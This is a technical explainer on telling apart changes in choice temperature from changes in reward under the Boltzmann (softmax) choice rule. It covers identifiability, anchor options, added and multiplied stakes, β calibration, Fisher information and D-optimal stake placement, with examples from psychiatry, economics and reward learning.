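# Parameter recovery and statistical power in designs that separate choice temperature from reward change

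## What does it mean to tell a change in choice temperature from a change in reward?

An agent's choices depend on how much it values each option and how closely its behaviour follows those values. Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers usually represent the first with a number called reward and the second with choice temperature, a term borrowed from physics. At a high temperature the agent often picks the option it values less, and at a low temperature it almost never does. If an agent begins to choose differently, the cause may therefore be a change in temperature or a change in reward.

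A psychiatrist whose patient stops working for rewards would want to know whether the rewards have lost their appeal or the patient's decisions have become erratic. Ordinary choice data often fit both explanations equally well because of the model most researchers use to interpret them.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

The Boltzmann rule, also called softmax, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × reward). The inverse temperature, β, is 1 divided by the temperature, so a high β means consistent choices. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the rule the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. It also underlies models of human behaviour and the method developers use to turn people's pairwise comparisons of AI outputs into a training signal.

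For two options A and B, write g for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The rule then reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × g)).

Only the difference in reward between the two options affects choice, so adding ten units to both changes nothing. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes how the agent chooses at random when β = 0 and always takes the better option as β grows without limit.

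A change of scale makes the rule easier to work with. The log-odds of A are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of not choosing it. Under the Boltzmann rule that ratio equals exp(β × g), so

log-odds of A = β × g.

With only two options, the exact shape of the curve is an assumption. Pitis derives the softmax form from a few axioms, chiefly that an agent's relative preference between two options should not depend on which other options are available. The derivation needs at least three options, because with two, any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies that axiom.

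### One drop in choices, many explanations

Suppose an agent has a β of 2 and A is worth one unit of reward more than B. The agent picks A 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2. Some weeks later it picks A 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. Several combinations of β and reward difference would produce the later rate.

| State of the agent | β | g | β × g | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
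| Later: noisier, same reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Later: same noise, A worth half as much | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Later: much noisier, A worth twice as much | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

In the last row, the agent values A more than it did before but picks it less often, so the drop alone does not show whether the reward rose or fell. The sign of g can still be inferred, because β is positive and an agent that picks A more than half the time therefore prefers A. If the share had fallen below 50%, extra noise alone could not have been the cause, because noise pulls choices towards an even split but not past it.

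Collecting more choices of the same kind does not help separate β from g. If the agent picks A on k occasions out of n, the probability of that particular sequence is P(A)^k × (1 − P(A))^(n−k), and P(A) depends on β and g only through their product. Multiplying β by any positive number and dividing g by the same number therefore leaves the probability of every possible data set unchanged. When the agent picks A about 73% of the time, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.23 with 100 choices and 0.023 with 10,000. The larger sample makes the estimate of the product ten times more precise but still cannot determine β and g separately.

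Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when unlimited data from a design would determine its value. In this design, the product β × g is identifiable, but β and g are not identifiable separately. Pitis shows more generally that scaling all rewards up and β down by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a claim about the "right" temperature has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of reward.

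Adding options does not solve the problem by itself, because choices among them show how large one reward difference is relative to another but leave the common scale unknown. Observing agents play against each other does not solve it either. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games, where a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like an erratic player in a high-stakes one.

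### Fixing the scale by convention

The usual solution is to fix the scale of the rewards by assumption. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on fitting AI models to individual users' preferences, requires the reward weights to be non-negative and sum to one. If two weights multiplied by β come to 3 and 1, then β must be 4 and the weights 0.75 and 0.25. This works only if the comparisons vary enough to determine each product. Virk and colleagues instead fix the length of the reward parameter vector. They show that if the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the rewards are still correct.

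Such a convention does little harm when an analyst is describing one agent at one time. When the analyst compares behavior before and after a suspected change, the convention determines whether they attribute the change to temperature or to reward. If every reward halves and the analyst makes the weights sum to one in both periods, the fitted temperature doubles and the weights stay the same. An analyst who instead fixes β at 1 in both periods will report that the rewards halved, although the data and the quality of fit are the same.

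van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, examine what this does to research on people. They start from the standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a person keeps a running value V for each option and updates it after each reward r:

new V = V + α × (γ × r − V).

The learning rate α sets how fast the value changes, and the reward weight γ sets how much a given payment is worth to the person. A softmax rule with inverse temperature β then turns values into choices.

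If V is written as γ × U and the values start at zero, dividing the learning rule by γ gives new U = U + α × (r − U), which does not contain γ. The softmax rule uses β × V, or β × γ × U, so choices depend on β and γ only through their product. The paper prints the ratio β/γ here, but its own algebra gives the product. Its conclusion still holds that the model is unidentified unless the researcher fixes either β or γ, and that α is identifiable whichever one is fixed. Any trait that correlates with β when γ is set to 1 will correlate with γ when β is set to 1.

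Their evidence that the choice of convention can alter a study's findings comes from two other kinds of model with the same defect. One is signal detection theory, which uses three quantities to describe how people detect a faint signal: the strength of the signal, the spread of the noise, and the person's criterion for answering "yes". Van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 participants with 200 trials each and made an outside factor affect only the criterion. When they fixed the noise at 1, as is usual, the factor correctly showed a strong correlation with the criterion. When they fixed signal strength instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the noise. When they fixed the criterion, the factor had only a weak negative correlation with signal strength and an even weaker one with noise.

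Van Maanen and Miletić also reanalysed their own data on human decisions and timing, using a model in which evidence for each answer builds up to a threshold. Under the original convention, people with a precise sense of time appeared to set higher thresholds. When the threshold was fixed, the same people appeared to gather evidence for wrong answers more slowly, and one association changed sign. They regard these findings as compatible when each parameter's units are taken into account, and they advise researchers to state the units. For the learning model, that means reporting β per unit of weighted reward.

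In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) pooled 392 sessions of a reward-learning task from six human datasets. They found that depression and anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, went with lower reward sensitivity more than with slower learning. Their model has no separate inverse temperature, β. Replacing reward sensitivity with a β that multiplies the learned values would leave every prediction unchanged, so the result fits "rewards are worth less to these people" and "learned values steer these people's choices less" equally well. This ambiguity does not affect the contrast they set out to test, between reward sensitivity and learning rate. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* reports both versions, with an inverse temperature in one family of models and a reinforcement sensitivity in its place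 in another.

### What choices reveal when the temperature is known

If β is known, the difficulty disappears, at least in theory. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) considered a Boltzmann agent with a given β in a world where each action brings a reward and leads to a new state. They proved that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Potential shaping gives each state a number and adds to each step's reward the discounted number of the next state minus that of the current one. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

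When β is known, multiplying all rewards by a constant changes a Boltzmann agent's behaviour, so that behaviour determines the scale of its rewards as well as their order. In the running example, g is the log-odds divided by β. If β is 2 in both periods, g fell from 1 to 0.5.

If an agent always picks the better option, its choices show which reward is larger but not by how much. A Boltzmann agent's choices are noisy, and it errs more often when the gap between the rewards is small, so the frequency of its errors measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of decision noise lack this property.

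Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong value of β only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of possible policies intact. That ranking is enough to tell what the agent would like done, but not whether a reward has shrunk. An analyst who measured β = 2 at the start, and keeps using it after β has fallen to 1, will compute g = 0.5 and wrongly report that the reward has halved. To avoid this error, the analyst needs to know β after the suspected change as well as before it.

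### Exact non-identifiability and poor precision

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues assumes unlimited data. Real experiments have perhaps a few hundred choices, which creates a second, milder problem. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for modellers in biology, distinguishes structural from practical identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data determine it precisely enough.

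The two failures look different in a profile likelihood, a curve that an analyst draws by fixing one parameter at a series of values and refitting the others each time. In the running example, any positive β fits the later choices perfectly once g is set to 1/β, so the profile for β is flat and stays flat however many choices are collected. In a sound design with too few choices, the profile has a broad peak that narrows as more choices are added.

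An optimisation routine applied to the running example can return a β and a g without any warning of the flat line, and which pair it returns may depend on where the search began. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026), written for models built from differential equations, lists treating such a failure as a numerical fault, when it comes from the model and the measurements, among common mistakes. The experiment has to provide the missing information, for instance through stakes of known size or anchor options whose rewards stay the same throughout. The tutorial also warns against applying an identifiability result from one measurement scheme to another, so each new design needs its own check.

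There is no agreed standard for how precisely the data must determine the parameters. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proposes that parameters count as practically identifiable when the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameter values, is invertible. Preston and colleagues use that condition for structural identifiability near a given parameter value, and they also require the remaining uncertainty to be acceptably small. This stricter requirement is the useful one for identifying the cause of a change, because the matrix can be invertible even when the standard error on g is 5, which is far too large to detect a move from 1 to 0.5.

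Simulation can help show whether a design's estimates are imprecise because of noise or because the choices contain too little information. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, a study of human motivation tasks, the researchers generated artificial choices and tried to recover the parameter values that produced them, first with realistic noise and then with none. Estimates of people's average valuations improved without noise, which suggests that noise had made them imprecise. Estimates of how much the valuations varied between items stayed mediocre even then, and the researchers concluded that the choices didn't contain enough information to fit the model.

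### Recovery and power

Parameter recovery is how closely a model fitted to simulated choices reproduces the parameter values used to simulate them. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size.

A design needs both statistical power and good parameter recovery. With 200 choices in each period, a standard test on the log-odds would detect the drop from 88% to 73% about 96% of the time, but the analyst could not tell whether β or g had changed. Conversely, recovery can look excellent across simulated agents whose β ranges from 0.1 to 10, even though the typical error is larger than the change from 2 to 1 that the experiment was meant to detect.

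## Which stakes and anchor options can separate the two at all?

An experimenter can separate β from g by adding a known reward to one option and varying the size of that reward, provided β and g stay constant. Changing the stakes by multiplying every reward by the same factor never separates them, however many choices the agent makes.

### Multiplying every reward

Suppose the experimenter pays every reward s times over, where s takes known values such as 1, 2 and 4. If the agent values s payments at s times one payment, the difference between A and B becomes s × g, and

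log-odds of A = β × s × g.

Dividing β by any positive number c and multiplying every reward by c still leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the log-odds become (β/c) × s × (c × g), which equals β × s × g at every value of s. The same holds for any number of options, because β, s and the rewards enter the Boltzmann rule only as a product. A plot of log-odds against s is a straight line through the origin with slope β × g, which a single stake already determines.

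The ambiguity remains in more elaborate models of noise. *Nested logit* (2026) covers choice models that sort options into groups and give each group its own scale, which works like an inverse temperature. Multiplying every scale by c and dividing every coefficient by c leaves every probability unchanged, so the analyst still has to set one scale to a fixed value.

What scaling does reveal is any part of the agent's behaviour that does not grow with the stakes. One such part is a fixed bias b, for example a habit of picking whatever is on the left, which gives

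log-odds of A = b + β × s × g.

In the running example, the log-odds of A fell from 2 to 1. Either β × g fell to 1, or β × g is still 2 and a new bias towards B subtracts 1. At ordinary stakes, the agent picks A 73% of the time under both explanations. If the stakes double, the fall in β × g gives log-odds of 2, so the agent picks A 88% of the time, while the bias gives 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent picks A 95% of the time.

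A lapse rate is the share of choices an agent makes at random whatever the stakes. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a model in which people follow the Boltzmann rule in 90% of cases and otherwise answer at random. With two options, such a person picks the better one at most 95% of the time. If the stakes quadruple, an agent with no lapses and log-odds of 1 at ordinary stakes would pick the better option 98% of the time, while the same agent with a 10% lapse rate would pick it 93% of the time. A higher lapse rate and a higher temperature both make an agent "noisier", but multiplying the stakes can distinguish them.

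### Adding a known reward

Suppose instead that the experimenter adds a known reward m to option A and leaves B alone. A negative m is a fee for choosing A. The reward difference is now m + g, so

log-odds of A = β × (m + g).

The earlier rescaling now fails because an agent with inverse temperature β/c and target reward c × g has log-odds of (β × m)/c + β × g, which match the original only if c is 1 or m is 0. Otherwise, m would also have to be c times larger for the log-odds to match, but the experimenter has already set m.

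A plot of log-odds against m is a straight line with slope β. It crosses zero at m = −g, the indifference point, where the agent picks A half the time. With unlimited data, two different stakes are enough. If the log-odds are L₁ at stake m₁ and L₂ at stake m₂, then

β = (L₂ − L₁) / (m₂ − m₁) and g = L₁/β − m₁.

A single stake, even a nonzero one, cannot separate β from g, because for any β some g fits the choices. How precisely a limited number of choices at each stake determines the line is a separate question.

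In the running example, the three accounts of the later behaviour agree at m = 0 and disagree elsewhere:

| State of the agent | β | g | Chooses A at m = −1 | At m = 0 | At m = 1 | Indifferent at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 50% | 88% | 98% | m = −1 |
| Later: noisier, same reward | 1 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% | m = −1 |
| Later: same noise, A worth half as much | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 95% | m = −0.5 |
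| Later: much noisier, A worth twice as much | 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 73% | 82% | m = −2 |

Changing only the temperature tilts the line around its indifference point, so an agent that was indifferent at a fee of one unit still is. The line shifts sideways, with the same slope, if only the reward changes.

The experimenter has to vary m both before and after the suspected change. Suppose the early data contain only choices at m = 0, and the experimenter later varies m and finds that β and g are both 1. The early log-odds of 2 could have come from β = 2 and g = 1, which would mean the agent has become noisier, or from β = 1 and g = 2, which would mean A has lost half its reward. More data from the later period cannot show which happened.

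Economists use added stakes to value things that have no market price. *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys* describes surveys in which people accept or reject a hypothetical sum, either as a fee for using a resource or as payment for giving it up. Because the sum varied, a survey of recreational fishermen could yield separate estimates of the influences on willingness to pay and the spread of the errors. A fee corresponds to a negative m, willingness to pay to g, and the spread of the errors to 1/β. *A new paradigm for valuing non-market goods using referendum data* argues that such answers are more informative than conventional choice data because they allow this separation. If each person answers only once, however, the spread includes both differences between people's valuations and noise in each person's choices. To diagnose a change in one agent,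 the experimenter has to make that agent repeated offers.

*Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) uses the same structure for journeys, where utility is a cost coefficient multiplied by the sum of the fare and the money value of the travel time. An analyst can fit β and g directly, or fit an ordinary logistic regression and divide its intercept by its slope to get g. Hess explains that both methods give the same likelihood, estimates and standard errors. The regression is easier to fit because its likelihood has no false peaks. In the direct fit, a search that starts with the wrong sign for β can drift towards β = 0 while g grows without bound.

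The method also works for an agent that makes no errors. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that such an agent behaves the same way in a single task when its rewards are rescaled. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gets round this by adding a known task reward to a person's unknown intrinsic reward. In its proof, the intrinsic reward of each state lies between −1 and 1, and the person chooses between staying in that state and moving to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the intrinsic reward plus the task reward must be at least 0. The next task reward then splits the remaining range in half, so ten tasks narrow a range of width 2 to about 0.002. A single error can send this search into the wrong half, so a Boltzmann agent, which does make errors, has to face each of several stakes many times.

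A fixed bias complicates the added-stake design. With a bias b, the log-odds become b + β × (m + g). The slope is still β, but the line crosses zero at m = −g − b/β. Suppose g is 1 throughout, b is −0.5 and β falls from 2 to 1. The indifference point moves from −0.75 to −0.5, and an analyst who ignores the bias will report that A lost a third of its reward. Hess similarly notes that the cost coefficient, which many researchers call a scale parameter, does not scale constants outside the bracket.

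Combining the two kinds of stake solves this problem. If the experimenter adds m to A and then multiplies all rewards by s, the log-odds are b + β × s × (m + g). Three conditions then determine all three unknowns:

- ordinary stakes with nothing added, where the log-odds are b + β × g;
- ordinary stakes with one unit added to A, where they are higher by β;
- doubled stakes with nothing added, where they are higher than at ordinary stakes by β × g.

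### Known rewards and unchanged rewards

An anchor option can replace the added stake. If the experimenter knows the reward difference between two anchors, the agent's choices between them give β. If the experimenter knows only that the difference has stayed the same, those choices give the ratio of the later β to the earlier one.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, use both facts to compare human teachers who share the same values but differ in β. A teacher's log-odds of choosing one item over another equal β times the difference in the items' utility. If that difference is known, dividing by it gives β. If it isn't, asking every teacher about the same pair puts their β values on a common scale. In 100 simulations with two teachers, whose β values were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error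 of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell a nearly random teacher from a reliable one but coarse for detecting a halving of β.

For a single agent, the periods before and after the suspected change take the place of the teachers. Suppose the agent chose anchor X over anchor Y with log-odds of 3 in the first period and 1.5 in the second. If the difference between X and Y has not changed, β has halved, whatever the size of that difference. In the running example, the log-odds of A also halved, so g is unchanged. If the log-odds for X over Y had stayed at 3, β would be unchanged and g would have halved.

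The two anchors must differ in reward, since an agent splits its choices evenly between equally good options at any temperature. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, include this condition in a theorem about learning one reward function from several judges, each with their own rationality coefficient. Their theorem requires that comparisons connect all the items and that the judges are linked through shared comparisons between items of unequal reward. Any other solution that fits equally well must then multiply every reward by a common factor, divide every judge's coefficient by the same factor, and perhaps add a constant to all rewards. Ratios between judges are therefore identifiable, but the absolute scale is not. (Their model also allows judges who systematically report the opposite of what they should, so the factor can be negative. With β always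 positive, that complication disappears.)

### Counting options before and after

Suppose the experimenter observes choices among K options in each of two periods. Each period's choices give K − 1 log-odds relative to a reference option, so the two periods give 2K − 2 numbers. Each period also has K − 1 unknown reward differences and an unknown β, which makes 2K unknowns in total. Setting β to 1 in the first period only chooses a unit, and it leaves 2K − 1 unknowns for 2K − 2 numbers.

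Whatever K is, the data provide one fewer number than there are unknowns, because each extra option adds two log-odds and two unknown rewards. Keeping one reward difference the same between periods removes the extra unknown. A difference involves two options, so one unchanged option is not enough, and the experimenter needs two with different rewards. Each unchanged option beyond the second provides a spare number, which can test whether the anchors really stayed the same.

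Experimenters may be confident that only one reward changed but not know which one. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over C stay at 2, while those of choosing B over C fall from 1 to 0.5. With β set to 1 and the reward of C set to 0 at the start, A is initially worth 2 and B is worth 1. Three accounts fit the later data exactly. The last column adds a fourth option, D, whose log-odds relative to C were 3 at the start and whose reward has not changed.

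| What changed | Later β | Later A | Later B | Later C | Predicted log-odds of D relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doubled and β halved | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B halved | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| C rose and β grew by half | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 3.5 |

In the last row, for example, the log-odds of A are 1.5 × (2 − 2/3) = 2 and those of B are 1.5 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.5, as observed. Each account has two unknowns in the later period, the new β and one new reward, and two log-odds to fit, so a perfect fit is no evidence for any of the accounts.

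Option D provides a third log-odds value, for which the accounts predict different values. D's reward cannot be the only one that changed, because the log-odds of A would then still be twice those of B, and they are now four times as large. Four options with different rewards are thus enough to identify a single changed reward. If the later log-odds of D were 2.4, none of these accounts would fit, which would mean that either more than one reward changed or the agent does not follow the Boltzmann rule.

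This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that only one option's reward changed. Log-odds of 1.5 for D would suggest that A doubled and β halved, but they would also fit an agent whose β stayed at 1 while B and D both lost half their reward. The second explanation is quite plausible if B and D are two kinds of food and the agent has just eaten. The experimenter should therefore choose an anchor that has little in common with the other options.

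### Estimating β from known rewards

Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback usually treat β, which describes how noisy the feedback is, as a fixed number (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026). Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β requires a calibration reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much such a calibration improves the inferred rewards.

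In their calibration phase, people see a complete reward function and give feedback as if it were their own. The reward is known, so β is the only unknown, and the researchers pick the value that makes the feedback most likely. Most of their tests used simulated people on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, with a reward for each of four colours. The researchers estimated β from four randomly chosen calibration rewards with five queries each, then used five more queries to infer an unknown reward. The simulated people demonstrated a route, compared two routes, or stopped a robot partway along its route.

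The average error in the estimated β was 0.05 to 0.06 for all three kinds of feedback. When the simulated people were very noisy, reward inference was much better with the estimated β than with a default of 1, and about as good as with the true value.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people on five reward functions, estimating β from four of them and inferring the fifth. For demonstrations, which people gave under time pressure with slippery controls, the estimated β worked better than the default (p = 0.02). For comparisons, which people answered almost without error, there was no significant difference (p = 0.34). The benefit was clearest when the algorithm could select the type of feedback (p = 0.0001). The size of these benefits is uncertain because there were only seven participants.

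Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose option A is better than B by one unit and the true β is 1, but the analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that B is better by one unit. The agent picks B by mistake 27% of the time. After seeing one such mistake, an analyst who assumes β = 1 still believes there is a 27% chance that A is better. An analyst who assumes β = 5 puts that chance below 1%, because an agent with β = 5 would almost never choose the worse option.

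Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β, so a low guess for β does little harm.

This asymmetry applies to regret, the reward a robot loses by acting on the inferred reward function. It doesn't apply to measuring the size of a reward, where assuming either twice or half the true β makes g wrong by a factor of two. In the simulations, when the default β was too low, regret stayed low, but the inferred reward values were further from the truth than those from the estimated β. A low guess for β is therefore not a safe choice for an analyst looking for a change in g.

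The calibrated β also has to apply to the choices of interest. In simulations of short-sighted people, the estimated β varied little between reward functions, and using it improved the inferred rewards. In simulations of people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the estimate varied more, and using it worked no better than using the default.

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a calibration reward into a person's head, which may be difficult outside the laboratory. They suggest estimating β by averaging over possible rewards instead. That would work only if the scale of the rewards were fixed in some other way, as it was in their experiments, where every reward function was a vector of four numbers with length one. Under that convention, as with weights that must sum to one, a general loss of interest would appear as a lower β.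 To compare two periods, researchers would need to repeat the calibration after the suspected change.

### When every reward shrinks together

The added-stake design assumes that a unit of m is always worth the same to the agent. Let k be the worth of one unit, so that

log-odds of A = β × (k × m + g).

At the start of the running example, β is 2 and k and g are both 1. Suppose m is money, and money becomes worth half as much to the agent while A keeps its value. The log-odds become 2 × (0.5 × m + 1), which equals 1 × (m + 2). An analyst who assumes that k is still 1 will wrongly report that β halved and A's reward doubled, although A is now worth twice as much money to the agent.

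Now suppose that money and A both lose half their worth. The log-odds become 2 × (0.5 × m + 0.5), or 1 × (m + 1), as if β had halved and no reward had changed. Hess draws the same distinction for income and travel. Income changes the money value of time if it affects only how much a traveller minds the cost, but if it multiplies the effects of cost and time equally, it cancels out of every such value and only changes the scale.

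A patient for whom everything, including money, is worth half as much makes the same choices as a patient whose decisions have become noisier. Adding more stakes and trials does not help, because k × m now shrinks along with g, so the factor c cancels as it did for multiplied stakes. Calibration has the same weakness, because a participant who cares half as much about points on a screen will appear to have half the β.

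Using different kinds of anchors makes a uniform loss of value less plausible but doesn't rule it out. If the anchors are money, food and rest, and the log-odds between them all halve, either β changed or all three lost exactly half their value. If the anchors' values change by different amounts, this causes other errors, but with enough anchors the analyst can detect the mismatch in the data. A uniform loss produces no mismatch, so the analyst needs evidence from outside these choices to rule it out.

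## How much does one choice reveal about temperature and about reward?

Any two different values of the added stake m would determine both β and g if data were unlimited. When an experimenter has only a few hundred choices to work with, poorly placed stakes can require ten times as many trials as well-placed ones. The most informative stakes lie on both sides of the indifference point, far enough from it that the agent has a clear preference but close enough that it still makes some errors.

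### The information in a single choice

Fisher information is the expected squared slope of the log-likelihood at the true parameter value. A steep slope means that a small error in the parameter makes the observed data noticeably less likely. With more than one parameter, the information is a matrix, and with many trials its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates.

Let η = β × (m + g) be the log-odds of choosing A, let p be the corresponding probability, and let y be 1 if the agent picks A and 0 if it picks B. The log-likelihood of one choice is

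y × η − ln(1 + exp(η)).

Its slope with respect to η is y − p, which has an average of zero and a mean square of p(1 − p).

The parameters of interest are log β and g. The logarithm is convenient because halving β always lowers log β by 0.69, whatever β was at the start. A small increase in log β changes η by η times as much, and a small increase in g changes η by β times as much. The slopes of the log-likelihood are therefore (y − p) × η for log β and (y − p) × β for g. Averaging their squares and their product gives the information matrix for one choice:

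| | log β | g |
|---|---|---|
| **log β** | p(1 − p) × η² | p(1 − p) × ηβ |
| **g** | p(1 − p) × ηβ | p(1 − p) × β² |

The Fisher information from one choice is p(1 − p) times the outer product of the vector (η, β) with itself. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, give the same structure for a wide family of models, with a weight that depends on the type of data. For log-odds the weight is p(1 − p), so an experimenter learns little from a choice they can already predict. The weight is 0.25 when the agent splits its choices evenly, 0.09 when it picks A 90% of the time and about 0.01 at 99%.

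The entry for log β contains η² as well as the weight. A choice at indifference carries the most information about g, but η is zero there, so the choice carries no information about β. This is because a noisy agent and a consistent one both split their choices evenly between equally good options.

### From one stake to two

In the running example, the agent starts with β = 2 and g = 1. At m = 0 its log-odds are 2 and p(1 − p) is 0.105, so all four entries of the matrix equal 0.42. The determinant is 0.42 × 0.42 − 0.42 × 0.42 = 0, so the matrix is singular (it has no inverse) and the variances of the separate estimates are infinite. Observing a thousand choices at the same stake multiplies every entry by a thousand, but the determinant is still zero.

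One additional choice at a fee of one unit, where the agent is indifferent, adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the entry for g and nothing to the others. The determinant becomes 0.42 × 1.42 − 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.42, so the matrix has an inverse. With 100 choices at each of the two stakes, the standard error is about 0.18 for log β and 0.10 for g.

For n₁ choices at log-odds η₁ and n₂ choices at log-odds η₂, the determinant is

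n₁ × n₂ × β² × w₁ × w₂ × (η₁ − η₂)²,

where w₁ and w₂ are the values of p(1 − p) at the two stakes. Cui (2022), in *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies*, derives this product form for several shapes of response curve. It is zero when the two stakes coincide, and close to zero when they nearly coincide or when the agent's choice at either one is almost certain. For a fixed total number of choices, n₁ × n₂ is largest when the experimenter splits them equally.

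### Stakes on both sides of indifference

Suppose the experimenter makes half of N choices at log-odds +η and half at −η. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix have opposite signs at the two stakes and cancel, so the estimates of log β and g are uncorrelated. Raising β makes the agent pick A more often at the good stake and less often at the bad one, whereas raising g makes it pick A more often at both. Neither pattern can pass for the other. The variances are

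- 1 / (N × p(1 − p) × η²) for log β;
- 1 / (N × p(1 − p) × β²) for g.

The best stakes for log β maximise p(1 − p) × η². Moving away from indifference increases η² but reduces p(1 − p), and the two effects balance when

η × (exp(η) − 1) = 2 × (exp(η) + 1).

The solution is η = 2.40, where the agent picks A 92% of the time at one stake and 8% at the other. The variance of log β is then about 2.28/N, the smallest that any arrangement of N choices between A and B at different stakes can give. For estimating g alone, the best choices are at the indifference point, where the variance of g is 4/(β²N).

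An experimenter who wants to know which of the two quantities changed must estimate both. The usual compromise is a D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix and so minimises the area of the joint confidence ellipse for the two parameters. Cui lists several alternatives, including A-optimality, which minimises the sum of the variances. Here that sum would depend on the unit of reward, because g has units and log β doesn't. The D-optimal stakes stay the same if the experimenter changes the unit or describes the line by its intercept and slope, so the published results for logistic regression apply directly to β and g.

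For symmetric stakes, maximising the determinant means maximising p(1 − p) × η. The condition is the same as before without the factor of 2:

η × (exp(η) − 1) = exp(η) + 1.

Both Cui and Atkinson and Woods obtain η = 1.5434, which corresponds to choice probabilities of 82% and 18%. With stakes at ±1.5434, the variance of log β is 2.89/N. This design needs 27% more trials than stakes at ±2.40 to measure β equally well, but stakes at ±2.40 need 90% more trials to measure g equally well.

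A third stake would not improve the D-optimal design. Atkinson and Woods explain how to check this with an equivalence theorem, which in this case scores a further choice at any log-odds η by

p(1 − p) × (6.89 + 2.89 × η²).

The design is optimal if the score never exceeds 2, the number of parameters. The score is 2 at ±1.54, 1.72 at indifference and 1.80 at ±2.40. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (Yang and Stufken, 2009) proves a more general result for available log-odds that run from −D to D. For any design with more than two stakes, some design with two symmetric stakes is at least as good, whichever function of the two parameters the experimenter wants to estimate, though the trials may have to be split unequally between the two stakes. However, a line can always be fitted through two points, so, as Atkinson and Woods note, a design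 with only as many levels as parameters leaves no way to check the model.

### Stakes on one side only

Experimenters may be reluctant to charge fees, or may only make the preferred option slightly more or less attractive. In the running example, suppose the agent is offered A once with no fee and once with a fee of half a unit. Its log-odds of choosing A are 2 and 1, so it prefers A in both cases. The information matrix is invertible, but the estimates of log β and g have a correlation of −0.94.

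At these two stakes, the true agent (β = 2, g = 1) picks A 88% and 73% of the time, while an agent with β = 2.6 and g = 0.8 picks it 89% and 69% of the time. With 100 choices at each stake, sampling error alone is about three or four percentage points, so we could rarely tell the two agents apart from the data. At the D-optimal stakes, fees of about 0.23 and 1.77, both agents pick A 82% of the time at the low fee, but at the high fee the true agent picks it 18% of the time and the other agent 7%.

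The table compares this design with others that use N choices, half at each stake.

| Log-odds at the stakes | Chooses A | Variance of log β | Variance of g | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.54 and 1.54 (D-optimal) | 18%, 82% | 2.89/N | 6.89/(β²N) | 0 |
| −2.40 and 2.40 (best for log β) | 8%, 92% | 2.28/N | 13.1/(β²N) | 0 |
| 0 only (best for g) | 50% | infinite | 4/(β²N) | undefined |
| 0 and 2.40 | 50%, 92% | 5.94/N | 8/(β²N) | −0.48 |
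| 1 and 3.18 | 73%, 96% | 13.1/N | 32.7/(β²N) | −0.86 |
| 1 and 2 | 73%, 88% | 29.2/N | 59.7/(β²N) | −0.94 |

With log-odds of 1 and 2, the experimenter needs about ten times as many trials to estimate log β as precisely as in the D-optimal design, and almost nine times as many for g. In the running example with 200 choices, the standard error of log β is 0.38 instead of 0.12, and that of g is 0.27 instead of 0.09. (If the agent preferred B at both stakes, the correlation would be positive and equally strong.)

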